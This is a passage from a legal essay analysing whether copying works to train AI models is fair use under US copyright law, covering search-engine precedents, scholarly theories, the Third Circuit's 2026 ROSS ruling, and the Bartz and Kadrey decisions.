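The Second Circuit found a limit three years later, in Fox News v. TVEyes (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and made them searchable, so that a subscriber could find every mention of a company. Subscribers could also watch, save and share ten-minute clips. The court held that offering the clips was not fair use, because they probably gave users all of the Fox programming they wanted. The trial judge had ruled that copying for search alone was fair, and Fox did not challenge that part on appeal. The decision therefore does not restrict automated indexing, but it is weak authority in favour of it.

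A New York trial court made a similar distinction in 2013. The monitoring company Meltwater collected news articles from the web and sent its subscribers excerpts as well as statistics about coverage. The Associated Press sued over the excerpts and won, but did not challenge the statistics, which the judge described as "an entirely separate service".

### Two explanations of why it is lawful

Sag observes that most of an author's rights concern communicating original expression to the public. Courts judge whether two works are too similar from the standpoint of an ordinary observer, and they seldom find that an unpublished draft infringes. He infers that fair use exists mainly to permit copying that does not threaten the author's control over that communication. On this view, making a search index is fair because the index does not substitute for reading the novel. An author cannot defeat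 this argument by pointing to lost indexing fees, since doing so assumes a right to charge for indexing.

The pattern is less regular than Sag suggests. Judge Curtis held in *Walker* that an unsold blueprint could be an infringing copy, without asking whether any member of the public had seen it. But Sag's theory explains why the indexing in *HathiTrust* was fair and the clips in *TVEyes* were not. It also spares judges from deciding which technologies deserve encouragement. Sag compares a developer who collects Instagram photographs to train software that identifies individual zebras with one who does the same for human faces. People may reasonably welcome the zebra software and fear the face software, but the copying is the same, and Sag would leave surveillance to other laws.

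In *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, Oren Bracha (2024) argues that copying purely for training should not need a defence. He calls the opposite view the "physicalist fallacy", the belief that a new physical copy matters in itself. If a lunar lander printed a poem on the dark side of the moon, where nobody would ever see it, Bracha would consider the printout as irrelevant to copyright as the use of a book as a doorstop, because nobody gains access to the poem as a poem. He considers a training copy irrelevant for the same reason, since software uses it to learn how people write, a skill that nobody has ever owned.

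On this account, Judge Reinhardt reached the right result in *Sega* but was wrong to read the Copyright Act as requiring Accolade to rely on fair use. Bracha answers that courts already limit the reproduction right in ways the Act does not mention. For example, they require substantial similarity and volitional conduct, meaning that a direct infringer must have caused the copy by its own act. A judge could likewise hold that a copy nobody will experience falls outside the right.

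On Sag's view, a developer must prove fair use, and a court will look at lost sales and perhaps at where the copies came from. Sag thinks a commercial developer may weaken its case by taking books from a shadow library without a good reason, although he would not make lawful access an absolute requirement. If Bracha is right, none of this matters as long as the copies are used only for training.

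Courts have not adopted Bracha's view, and he acknowledges that since *Sega* they have consistently treated non-expressive copies as infringing unless fair use excuses them. Digital files also differ from the poem on the dark side of the moon because people can read them. Anyone with access to Anthropic's research library could open *The Lost Night* and read it from beginning to end. Bracha accepts that his argument no longer applies if someone also uses training copies in a way that gives access to the expression. A court would then have to find out what the developer did and planned to do with its files, so the threshold question would be less simple than he hopes.

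### Better treatment for machines than for people?

In *Copyright for Literate Robots* (2016), Grimmelmann warned that copyright law was coming to favour machine readers over human ones. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), the Second Circuit held that it was not fair use for scientists at an oil company to photocopy journal articles to keep and consult later. The same court later held that Google's copying of more than twenty million books without paying for a licence was fair use. Texaco would have had a better defence if a computer program, rather than a scientist, had been reading the copies.

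Supporters of non-expressive use can reply that Texaco and Google copied for different purposes. Texaco's scientists wanted to read the articles, which is the use publishers sell, and publishers had already set up a workable system of photocopying licences. Google's software used the books only to build an index. On this view, the two cases were treated differently because of what copyright protects, which need not reflect any preference for machines.

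That answer works well for search, but it becomes less convincing as software gets better at summarizing text. A company today could have a language model summarize the same articles in new words for its scientists. If the summaries contained none of the authors' expression, the copying might count as non-expressive, even though the scientists learned most of what they would have learned from the photocopies. The rule would then reward the company for having software read the articles in place of its scientists.

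### Analysis or competition?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation that also filed a brief in *Kelly*, makes the argument for AI developers most plainly. *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (January 2026) states that "Fair Use Protects Analysis—Even When It's Automated". It places AI training "squarely within that tradition", on the grounds that a model analyses patterns across many works and is not meant to replace any of them. EFF adds that requiring licences would favour the largest companies, because few others could afford to license millions of works.

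EFF is right about automation. None of the five appeals courts held the use of a machine against the copier, and researchers who analyse thousands of scientific papers rely on the same principle. But EFF uses "analysis" to describe both HathiTrust's use of books to tell people where words appeared in them and a developer's use of books to build a product that writes. None of the five courts considered a product that writes.

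Benjamin Sobel (2019), in *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, agrees that a use is fair if its value comes from something other than protected expression, such as facial recognition. A photographer chooses the lighting and the angle, but the software learns the geometry of the sitter's face, which does not come from the photographer. Sobel contrasts this with "market-encroaching" uses, such as training a program on music so that it can compose music. To succeed, that program must learn what makes the originals pleasing to hear. If its music is cheaper to license, it may displace human composers from some kinds of work, such as background music.

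Sobel argues that market-encroaching uses cannot rely on the reasoning behind *Google Books* and that nobody should assume fair use will cover them, though he does not claim they are always unlawful. In a 2017 article he warned that a ruling against developers could halt valuable research or drive it abroad, while a ruling in their favour could divert earnings from the people whose work trained the models. He favours a system that makes paid use easier, rather than a simple ban by the courts. Fair use cannot provide that system because it either permits a use free of charge or leaves it infringing.

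Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, objects more directly that generative models exploit expression itself, so their developers cannot describe the copying as a search for facts. The training process gives her argument some support, because the software scores the model against each author's exact words.

Sag replies that a model usually keeps only abstractions. Early in training, a language model might continue the phrase "the girl with the dark" with "watermelon". After many examples, it gives "hair" a much higher probability, and this change doesn't come from any single book. He admits that models sometimes memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, and he does not count training as non-expressive when that happens. Otherwise, he thinks what a model learns is no more protected than the frequency of a word.

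Bracha answers Sobel on competition by pointing out that every novelist learns from earlier novels and then competes with them, and that copyright treats this as a benefit. He concludes that lost sales matter only if the competing product gives people access to the original author's expression.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Sag asks whether an author's expression reaches the public, while Sobel asks what gives the use its value. Both questions lead to the same conclusion about a search engine, because the public receives no expression and the service does not depend on how well anyone writes. They can lead to different conclusions about a language model. Claude may never repeat a sentence Bartz wrote, yet it may write better because Anthropic trained it on authors like her.

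### A word counter, a spam filter and a text generator

Applied to three systems, the theories give these results:

| System | What people receive | Sag | Bracha | Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency counter | Numbers | Fair | No infringement | Fair |
| Spam filter | A decision about each message | Fair | No infringement | Fair |
| Text generator | New prose | Usually fair, unless it reproduces its training text | No infringement if the copies serve only for training | Uncertain |

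The word counter looks like the easiest case. A program that reports how often each word appears in *The Lost Night* needs a complete copy of the novel, but nobody could reconstruct a sentence from the totals. The *Google Books* decision applies almost exactly, because the ngrams tool counted words in millions of books.

But the answer changes if the program counts longer sequences. Suppose it records in a table which word follows each run of ten words. In one novel almost every such run occurs only once, so another program could start with the first ten words and print nearly the whole book from the table. Each entry would be a fact about the text, and together the entries would be a copy of it. Whether a system holds a copy therefore depends on how much of the author's wording someone could recover from it, even if the developer says it stores only statistics.

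A simple spam filter also counts words. It learns from one set of spam emails and one set of wanted emails, most of them copyrighted. For a new message containing the words w₁ to wₙ, it starts with the overall odds that a message is spam and multiplies them by P(wᵢ | spam) / P(wᵢ | wanted) for each word. If "prize" appears in 10% of spam and 0.5% of wanted mail, its presence multiplies the odds of spam by 20. The filter shows the user only whether it classified the message as spam.

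All three theories permit the spam filter, but it exposes a weakness in Sobel's account. A photographer doesn't create the facial geometry in a photograph, but an email's author does choose its words, and the filter works because spammers tend to choose certain ones. So the filter gets some of its value from the way people write. It is harmless because it doesn't offer anyone an email to read in place of the originals. It may ruin the spammer's business, but only in the way that Turnitin reduces demand for ready-made essays. Sobel's theory therefore depends more on competition than on the difference between expression and fact.

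A text generator also uses probabilities, and it is technically close to a filter. A filter uses them to judge a message that somebody else wrote, while a generator uses them to choose one word after another until it has written a page. If the page copies nothing from the training books, Sag's theory treats the generator much like the filter, but Sobel's does not, because readers may buy the generator's writing instead of the books.

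Both sides can cite the search cases. In *Google Books* the Second Circuit asked whether the copy offered the public a competing substitute for the original. Read literally, that test helps developers, because a new thriller by Claude is not a copy of Bartz's novel. But the judges were describing a service that directed people to books and could not satisfy anyone who wanted to read one. They had no reason to consider a machine that copies novels and then writes new ones, so their reasoning protects the copies that nobody reads but does not settle how courts should treat the machine's output.

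## What did the first appeals court to rule on AI training decide?

On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first US appeals court to decide whether copying works to train an AI system is fair use. It ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The tool generated no text of its own and showed users only passages from public court opinions. In that respect it was closer to HathiTrust's book search than to Claude.

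### What ROSS copied

Nobody owns the text of US court opinions. Lawyers pay for Westlaw partly because its editors add headnotes, which summarise an opinion's points of law and link to the relevant passages. According to *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), the editors try to keep each headnote under 800 characters. They generally follow the court's language, but a headnote also has to make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

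Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language instead of searching by keyword. ROSS had about ten million opinions to search, but it also needed examples to teach its software which passages answer which questions. It asked Thomson Reuters for a licence to Westlaw's content and was refused, according to the law firm Finnegan.

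ROSS then hired LegalEase Solutions, which sold it about 25,000 training memos. Freelance lawyers wrote the memos using a guide that explained how to turn Westlaw headnotes into legal questions but told them not to simply copy and paste. Each memo contained a question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the lawyers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant.

Suppose a headnote read, "A landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach waives the right to evict for it." A memo writer could ask, "Does a landlord who accepts rent after learning of a breach waive the right to evict for it?" The "great" answer would usually be the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. From thousands of such examples, the software learned patterns that connect questions with the passages that answer them.

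ROSS advertised its service as an alternative to Westlaw at a similar price, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020. ROSS closed its platform the next year, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

ROSS's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions, even though the questions differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the headnotes, questions and opinions, and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of the headnotes, which the court found infringed.

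### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Stephanos Bibas normally sits on the Third Circuit, but he heard this case as a trial judge in the District of Delaware. In September 2023 he left both the originality of the headnotes and fair use to a jury. He thought then that the training could be transformative if, as ROSS maintained, the software had only analyzed language patterns to find quotations from opinions.

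Bibas issued his new ruling on 11 February 2025, the first in which a US court reached a conclusion on fair use in AI training, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. He now held that ROSS had infringed the 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not transformative, because ROSS took them to make it easier to develop a competing tool. "Wisdom does not always find me," he wrote. ROSS later complained that he had reversed course days before trial. In its petition to the Third Circuit, ROSS Intelligence (2025) stressed that its answers had never included Westlaw content.

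Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for a panel of three, upheld the result but took a different view on two points:

| Question | Bibas, 2025 | Third Circuit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are the headnotes original? | Yes, even if they quote an opinion word for word | Yes, but no ruling on word-for-word quotations |
| Purpose of the use | Against ROSS | Against ROSS |
| Nature of the work | For ROSS | Slightly for ROSS |
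| Amount taken | For ROSS | Against ROSS |
| Effect on the market | Against ROSS | Against ROSS |

### Why a hidden step did not supply a new purpose

ROSS called its use "spectacularly transformative" in its opening brief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Urges 3rd Cir. to Reverse First AI Training Fair Use Ruling* (2025). Lawyers read headnotes on Westlaw, whereas ROSS used them only to train its software and never showed them to customers.

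Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges accepted this was "arguably" a slight difference. But they judged the training by what ROSS was training the software to do. Westlaw uses headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a product with the same purpose. The court therefore called the use "minimally transformative, at best".

According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, ROSS conceded at the June 2026 hearing that "at some level" its product and Westlaw were the same to a user, which made it easier for the court to focus on the finished product.

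However, a shared purpose cannot be the whole explanation. Accolade and Connectix both won, even though Accolade's games entertained Genesis owners, as Sega's did, and Connectix's software ran the same games as Sony's console. If courts describe purposes broadly enough, every company has the same purpose as its competitors.

ROSS also relied on *Google Books*. The Third Circuit answered that Google's search had a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, whereas ROSS sent no one to Westlaw and wanted to replace it. The distinction is fair, but it depends on competition and has little to do with whether a person or a machine read the headnotes.

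Mark Davies, the lawyer for ROSS, put more weight on ASTM v. UpCodes, which the same court had decided in April. He began by asking the judges to reverse because of it (Third Circuit, 2026). UpCodes had republished technical standards that lawmakers had incorporated into building codes. The court held that this was probably fair use, even though UpCodes copied the standards word for word, because republishing them told people what the law was.

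ROSS's customers also saw only the law, but ROSS had copied private summaries, while UpCodes had copied standards that had become part of the law. Sterne Kessler adds that the owner of the standards in *UpCodes* had failed to prove that it was losing its market, and that Thomson Reuters seemed better able to prove this.

### Ease and necessity

The need to copy explains why Accolade won and ROSS lost better than the shared purpose does. Accolade could not learn how a game communicated with the Genesis without copying Sega's code. ROSS's contractors could have written their questions from ten million opinions that ROSS was free to copy. They used headnotes because these were "an easy way" to frame questions, a phrase the court took from the evidence. The court held that, "[u]nlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

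*Connectix* does not help ROSS, because efficiency mattered there only to the number of copies, and ROSS didn't need to copy any headnotes.

*Oracle* is harder to reconcile with the distinction, because the Supreme Court excused Google's copying without requiring that it be strictly necessary. Google's supporters can argue that the company copied what programmers already knew how to use, a justification ROSS could not offer. Still, copying can be much more than convenient without being the only way to do something.

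ROSS could fairly say that cost matters more to a small company than to an established one. Writing 25,000 questions from the opinions alone would have taken longer, and Thomson Reuters would not sell ROSS a licence. But the refusal did not stop ROSS from studying the law, because Thomson Reuters withheld only its own summaries of opinions that ROSS already had.

### Why a tiny share was still too much

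ROSS told the court that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. In its petition it gave the figure as 0.076% of over 28 million, or at least 21,000 headnotes, so the percentage seems to count all the headnotes that went into the memos. The court held that ROSS had infringed 2,243 headnotes, less than 0.01% of the collection.

According to Brinsa, the court rejected the argument for two reasons. First, the test is whether a copier took more than it needed, and ROSS needed none of the headnotes. Second, it considered each headnote a complete work, so ROSS had taken thousands of small works in full rather than a tiny part of one large work.

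Bibas had given this factor to ROSS because the public never received the headnotes. He followed *Google Books*, in which the Second Circuit looked at how much of a work the copier made available to people who might use it as a substitute. The appeals court instead looked at how much ROSS took and whether it had a reason for taking it. This disagreement could matter to any developer whose model does not reproduce its training text, because Bibas's approach would count the absence of copied text in the output in the developer's favour, while the appeals court's approach would still require the developer to justify what it copied.

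The nature of the work helped ROSS slightly, because the headnotes were largely factual and Thomson Reuters had already published them. The court wrote that if good faith still matters in fair use, it weighed against ROSS. A footnote describes how ROSS tried to get into Westlaw with an investor's login after being told that this broke the terms of use, and how one employee posed as a lawyer in solo practice when asking about an account.

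### Which market did ROSS harm?

Commentators give different accounts of the market factor. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the Third Circuit ruled out fair use wherever a market for licensing training data exists or is emerging. Brinsa, who quotes the opinion in detail, writes that Thomson Reuters won this factor because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market.

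The second account fits the court's statement of its holding much better. Montgomery-Reeves wrote there that ROSS "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the headnotes for a highly similar purpose, and she did not mention licences. The evidence she described elsewhere, of advertisements, prices and customers who switched, also concerns ordinary competition. Mills may have had the trial ruling in mind, because Bibas held in 2025 that harm to a potential market for training data was enough. Such a market was plausible, because Thomson Reuters had itself used headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw.

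If only lost sales of the original product count, a developer can still win by showing that its model does not replace the works it learned from. If lost licence fees are enough, it will probably lose this factor wherever publishers sell training licences, even if nobody buys fewer books. The Second Circuit refused to count lost licence fees for search in *HathiTrust*, so counting them here would have put the two appeals courts in conflict. If Mills's account is right, the ruling is much broader than the court's summary of it.

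### Was the court right about the headnotes?

ROSS asked the appeals court whether a short quotation or paraphrase of a judge's holding can be copyrighted, according to the court records in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. ROSS relied partly on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect an expression when there are only one or a few ways to express the idea, because owning the words would then mean owning the idea.

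Dave Hansen's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". The concern about merger is reasonable because a headnote must state the law accurately, and Westlaw tells its editors to be brief and stay close to the court's wording, which leaves few ways to write one.

But the 2,243 headnotes are poor examples of merger. Bibas chose them because the memo questions resembled the headnotes and not the opinions, so the judge who wrote each opinion had already put the point differently. There were therefore at least two ways to express each point, though perhaps not many more. The Third Circuit also avoided the hardest case by not deciding whether a headnote that copies an opinion word for word can be original.

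It is less clear that ROSS wanted the editors' wording. It probably most needed to know which passage answered which question, and the links between headnotes and opinions supplied much of that information. Thomson Reuters won because the memo writers had also kept the wording. If they had used the same links but written every question in their own words from the opinions, Thomson Reuters would have had a much weaker claim over the text of the headnotes.

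The fair use ruling is also hard to reconcile with the theory that copying is lawful when nobody receives the author's expression. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Bibas for ignoring comparable cases on plagiarism detection and library digitisation. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* made a similar point about *Google Books*. The appeals court addressed that part of the criticism by discussing *Google Books*.

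The court did not adopt Sag's theory. Under that theory, ROSS should have had a strong defence, because the public received none of Westlaw's expression and the software did not generate anything that could resemble it. The result is closer to Sobel's view that the absence of human readers is not enough to justify a use that encroaches on the author's market.

### What if people had used the headnotes by hand?

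The copying in this case was not very automated. Freelance lawyers read the headnotes and wrote the memo questions, which Bibas compared with the headnotes to decide whether ROSS had infringed. On appeal, ROSS did not dispute that it was responsible for the lawyers' copying.

Under the court's reasoning, ROSS would almost certainly have lost even if it had hired fifty researchers to answer lawyers' questions by email instead of building software, and had given them a card index of the same 25,000 questions, adapted from the same headnotes, to help them find passages quickly. The cards would have reproduced the same wording for the same purpose, and ROSS could still have written its own. Customers would still have seen only public opinions, and some would still have left Westlaw.

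The result would change if the researchers read Westlaw and remembered what they learned. Reading a headnote does not reproduce it, so Thomson Reuters would have no copyright claim, although its contract terms might forbid using the service this way. Software cannot learn from a headnote without copying it, so it is at a disadvantage even though the court did not treat automated learning as worse than human learning. ROSS hoped automation would help its case because it turned the headnotes into training data that nobody would read, but the court gave that very little weight.

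### How far the ruling reaches

The court called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's tool was not generative. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, copyright lawyers still expect parties to test the court's reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. World IP Review's *Why Thomson Reuters v Ross is no 'ordinary copyright case'* (2026) suggests that plaintiffs and judges may reuse the court's approach to fair use.

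In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, the Copyright Alliance's Kevin Madigan (2026) takes the broader view that the decision should worry generative AI defendants. There is a good case for this view, because a developer can no longer assume that training is transformative merely because users never see the training data. If a court looks at what the finished model is for, an author can point to anything the model does that competes with her work. The distinction between copying for ease and copying out of necessity also helps authors, because a developer that used pirated books to save time or money has come close to admitting that it copied for ease.

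But two facts made the case against ROSS unusually simple. Its product had one function, which was also Westlaw's. A general-purpose model can write a thriller, correct a spreadsheet formula or explain a lease, so a court cannot easily name one ultimate purpose to compare with a novel's. ROSS could also have used the judicial opinions, which were free, instead of the headnotes Westlaw's editors wrote from them. With more work, it could have written much the same questions from the opinions, whereas a developer training on *The Lost Night* has no comparable substitute for that novel.

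The ruling binds federal trial courts only within the Third Circuit. Courts in California and New York, where authors have brought many of the largest cases against AI developers, may follow its reasoning or reject it.

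## Is training a model legally like a person learning from books?

Companies that train generative AI often compare training to people learning to write, which needs no licence. In June 2025, two judges on the federal trial court for northern California considered this comparison within two days of each other. Both ruled for the developer on training, but William Alsup relied on the comparison and Vincent Chhabria rejected it.

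### Why Alsup separated the library from the training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic told Judge Alsup that it had copied books for a single purpose, to train models. The authors who sued said there were at least two uses, because Anthropic first built a library and then trained on selections from it. Alsup agreed with them, based on what Anthropic had done with the files rather than what it had intended. Some of the pirated books were never used for training. Anthropic kept books even after deciding not to train on them, and hundreds of engineers could copy the files for other purposes. Because training was only one use of the library, a good defence of training could not excuse the whole collection.

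Alsup therefore applied the four fair use factors to three sets of copies:

| Factor | Training copies | Scans of purchased books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount taken | For Anthropic | For Anthropic | Against |
| Effect on the market | For Anthropic | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair | Fair | Not fair |

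Anyone who buys a book may keep it. Anthropic's contractors destroyed each paper copy when they scanned it, so the company had no more copies than it had bought, and nothing suggested that it had shared the scans with outsiders. The authors objected that they could have charged more for digital copies. Alsup accepted this but held that copyright does not entitle an owner to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. The law also allowed Anthropic to buy second-hand copies, from which the authors earned nothing.

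The pirated books were different because each one replaced a copy that Anthropic could have bought. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic cited *Sega* to argue that only the ultimate use of a copy matters. Alsup answered that Accolade had bought its cartridges before copying them, and that the reverse engineering cases gave nobody an "artificial head start". He doubted that anyone could justify pirating a book that was for sale, even to train a model and delete the file at once. He did not have to decide this because Anthropic had kept all the files. He ordered a trial over the pirated library, and Anthropic settled before it began.

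### The comparison with schoolchildren

The authors themselves argued that training Claude was like training a person to read and write, and that they should be able to refuse. Alsup replied that authors can't stop people from learning from their books: "Everyone reads texts, too, then writes new texts." A reader may have to pay for a book once, he reasoned, but charging her again whenever she rereads it, remembers it or draws on it would be "unthinkable". The authors also complained that Anthropic wanted the creative elements of their books. Alsup answered that a person could memorise the modern classics and write in a blend of their styles without infringing copyright.

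This reasoning explains why Alsup regarded learning as a legitimate purpose, but it does not excuse the copying, because a person who reads makes no copies. He excused the copying by holding that any copies the training reasonably required shared its transformative purpose. The authors pointed out that Anthropic could have used other books, or paid staff to write good examples. Alsup accepted this but held that copying need only be reasonably necessary. He reasoned that a model needs billions of words, so using any one work was "about as reasonable as the next". This looks more lenient than the standard the Third Circuit later applied to ROSS.

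The comparison matters most to the market factor. The authors predicted that Claude would lead to a flood of books competing with theirs. Alsup assumed they were right and held that it made no difference. He compared their complaint to one that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works", and cited *Sega* for the principle that copyright does not protect authors against competition.

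Because of this comparison, Alsup needed no evidence about how many books people would write with Claude or whose sales would fall. If the comparison is wrong, a court has to look for that evidence. The rest of his ruling would stand, including his view that authors have no right to a market in training licences and his warning that the case would have been different if Claude had given users infringing text.

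### Chhabria's reply

Thirteen authors, including Junot Díaz and Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from shadow libraries. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Judge Alsup's comparison of training a model to teaching children to write "inapt". He said teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity. He thought that training without permission would often be unlawful, but Meta won because these authors had offered no evidence that Llama would dilute the market for their books.

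Chhabria also rejected the comparison when it would have hurt Meta. A group of law professors had argued that a model training on a book is like a person reading one, so Meta was using the books for their ordinary purpose and the use was not transformative. He disagreed because software learns by guessing missing words and correcting itself billions or trillions of times, which is not how anyone reads. He added that a tool open to everyone could "exponentially multiply creative expression" in a way that teaching individuals cannot.

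So the same ability to multiply writing counted for Meta on purpose and potentially against it on market harm. This is consistent because the two factors cover different questions. But it also means that the comparison with reading does not naturally favour developers. If training is reading, an author can reply that she charges people to read her work.

The two judges also disagreed about the acquisition of the books. Chhabria held that a court must judge a download in light of its ultimate purpose, so the justification for Meta's training also covered its downloads. The disagreement is partly about facts, since the evidence before Chhabria showed that Meta had downloaded the books to train Llama, whereas Anthropic had built a general library. But the judges also differ in principle, because Alsup doubted that training could excuse piracy even without the library.

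Rightsholders welcomed Chhabria's answer. The Copyright Alliance's *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* calls the schoolchildren comparison absurd because models write so fast and can memorise so much. By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) argues that AI has so far tended to enhance human creative work rather than replace it. Both could be right, because a tool can help its users and still take sales from writers whose books it was trained on.

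### The Copyright Office's objections

The U.S. Copyright Office had rejected the comparison a month before either ruling, in Part 3 of its AI report. Its first point was that people have no general right to copy works in order to learn from them. A student may not copy every book in the library to educate herself; she has to buy or borrow them. The Office saw no reason to give "greater latitude for copying simply because it is done by a computer".

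It then compared human reading with model training. People keep imperfect impressions of what they read, filtered through their personalities, memories and views of the world. Developers make perfect copies, which their software analyses almost instantly. The resulting model can create "at superhuman speed and scale".

The comparison to a student is a strong argument against a developer that pirates its books, and Judge Alsup reached the same result through different reasoning. It is weaker against a developer that buys them, since a student who has bought a book may learn from it as she likes. The point about perfect copies applies to the training files, but the model's weights are closer to a reader's memory, and they may hold mostly patterns.

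A developer can lose the argument about human learning and still have a good defence. The Office did not conclude that training is usually unfair, and it thought that training a general model on a large and varied collection "will often be transformative". For example, a model that learned partly from copies of the novel *The Big Sleep* may correct grammar or translate emails, which are not purposes people buy the novel for. The Office was much less sympathetic to a model trained on an animated series to make new pictures of its characters, and it put a model trained on music to make new music for the same listeners somewhere in between.

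### Fair learning

Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made the academic case for developers in *Fair Learning* (2021), before the current lawsuits began. They argue that courts should ask what the copier wants from a work. A company building a self-driving car copies photographs of stop signs to teach its software to recognise them. It does not want the photographer's lighting or composition, which are the parts copyright protects. The software cannot use the unprotected parts without copying the whole picture, so Lemley and Casey would usually treat the copy as fair.

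Lemley and Casey apply the same principle to people. The scientists at Texaco wanted the ideas in the journal articles, and photocopying was the most convenient way to get them. A court that accepted this principle would not favour machine readers over human ones, although it would have to rethink *Texaco*.

They also argue that no developer could license every work in a training set, which may contain millions of works with thousands of owners. If owners could refuse, they say, nobody would train the model and authors would still not be paid. Meta's experience gives this some support. According to Chhabria's opinion, Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but individual authors usually held the rights, and no organisation could license them collectively. Chhabria was not persuaded, because he thought companies that expect to earn billions or trillions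 of dollars "will figure out a way" to pay.

*Fair Learning* may help Anthropic less than its title suggests. Lemley and Casey say the fair use question becomes "much tougher" when a developer copies in order to capture expression, as with a system that writes songs in the style of Ariana Grande. They assumed that a text generator needs examples of how people ordinarily put words together, not how a particularly good writer does. Alsup accepted evidence that Anthropic valued the authors' books for their expression, which puts *Bartz* close to the limit of Lemley and Casey's argument.

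### What human learners pay for

*Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (Brauneis, 2024) starts from the rules that apply to people. Brauneis could not photocopy a library's copy of a novel by Rachel Louise Snyder, one of the writers who sued Meta, and defend himself by swearing that his own writing would never resemble hers. Copying for teaching is not automatically exempt either. Three publishers sued Georgia State University over 48 excerpts it had copied for students. After more than a decade, the court held that 37 were fair use and 11 were not, and the university never claimed it could copy a whole book.

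Human authors pay for much of what they learn from. Brauneis estimates that American households own about 14.3 billion books and thinks people bought the vast majority of them. He responds to the claim that journalists never paid Hemingway's estate for learning to write short sentences by saying that some of them surely bought a Hemingway novel.

That is true, but they paid for the book, and the estate could not charge them again for imitating the sentences. If a court treated Anthropic the same way, Anthropic would have to buy one copy of each book, which is roughly what Alsup required. Brauneis's examples do not show that it should also need a licence for training.

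Brauneis has a stronger argument against treating training as a kind of reading. US copyright law gives owners control over copying even in private, but over performance and display only in public. Brauneis thinks this distinction makes sense because people forget. Someone who hears a song once cannot play it back perfectly or study it bar by bar. If everyone had a perfect memory, showing someone a work in private would be as good as giving them a copy, and the law would probably be very different.

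Training software does not have a human reader's limits. Brauneis uses an estimate that GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion words in three months. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 76,000 years to read that much without a break. Many people could divide up the reading, but he points out that they would need permanent copies to do it consistently. Training is therefore more than reading, because the software can do what people could do only with copies.

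Brauneis also objects that if training were treated as reading, developers could train on pirated files as freely as on purchased ones, because reading a pirated book does not infringe copyright. Alsup avoided this result only by treating the acquisition of the books as a separate use.

Brauneis also challenges the idea that training should be allowed because it is "non-expressive". If that means the output does not copy anyone's protected expression, the same is true of what most people write after learning to write, so the rule would excuse a student's photocopies too. If it means that software does not enjoy the works, he considers the difference real but irrelevant, because copyright protects a book's educational value as well as the pleasure of reading it.

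These arguments defeat the claim that training should be free because it is just like reading, but they don't show that training isn't fair use. Google's book scanning was nothing like a person reading either, and it was still fair use.

### Which differences matter in law?

Perfect copying only puts a developer in the same position as a student at a photocopier, because both need a defence.

Speed is more important. An author loses nothing extra if software reads her book in a second instead of a week, but she may lose a good deal if the finished model can write a competing book in an hour. Chhabria's objection concerns the writing, so it applies mainly to the market factor.

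The schoolchildren comparison also leaves out who owns the learner. A teacher who trains thirty good writers does not own their skill. Those writers can leave, compete with each other and keep what they earn. Anthropic owns Claude's weights, can run them on as many machines as it can afford, and sells access to the model. As Brauneis points out, a computer has no purposes of its own, so the comparison should be between people who learn and people who automate. Under US law the defendant is a company making a product, and the first fair use factor considers its commercial purpose, which would make little sense for a child learning to write.

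Human readers, unlike a company's software, also need the freedom to think about what they have read without paying for it. Alsup was right that charging people for remembering a book would be unthinkable, but a training fee would not charge anyone for private thought. The company could pay once, before training, and everyone could go on reading and remembering as before. Protecting readers' freedom is therefore not a reason to reject such a fee, though there may be other good reasons, including its cost and the value of the models to people who write with them.

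### The Justice Department takes a side

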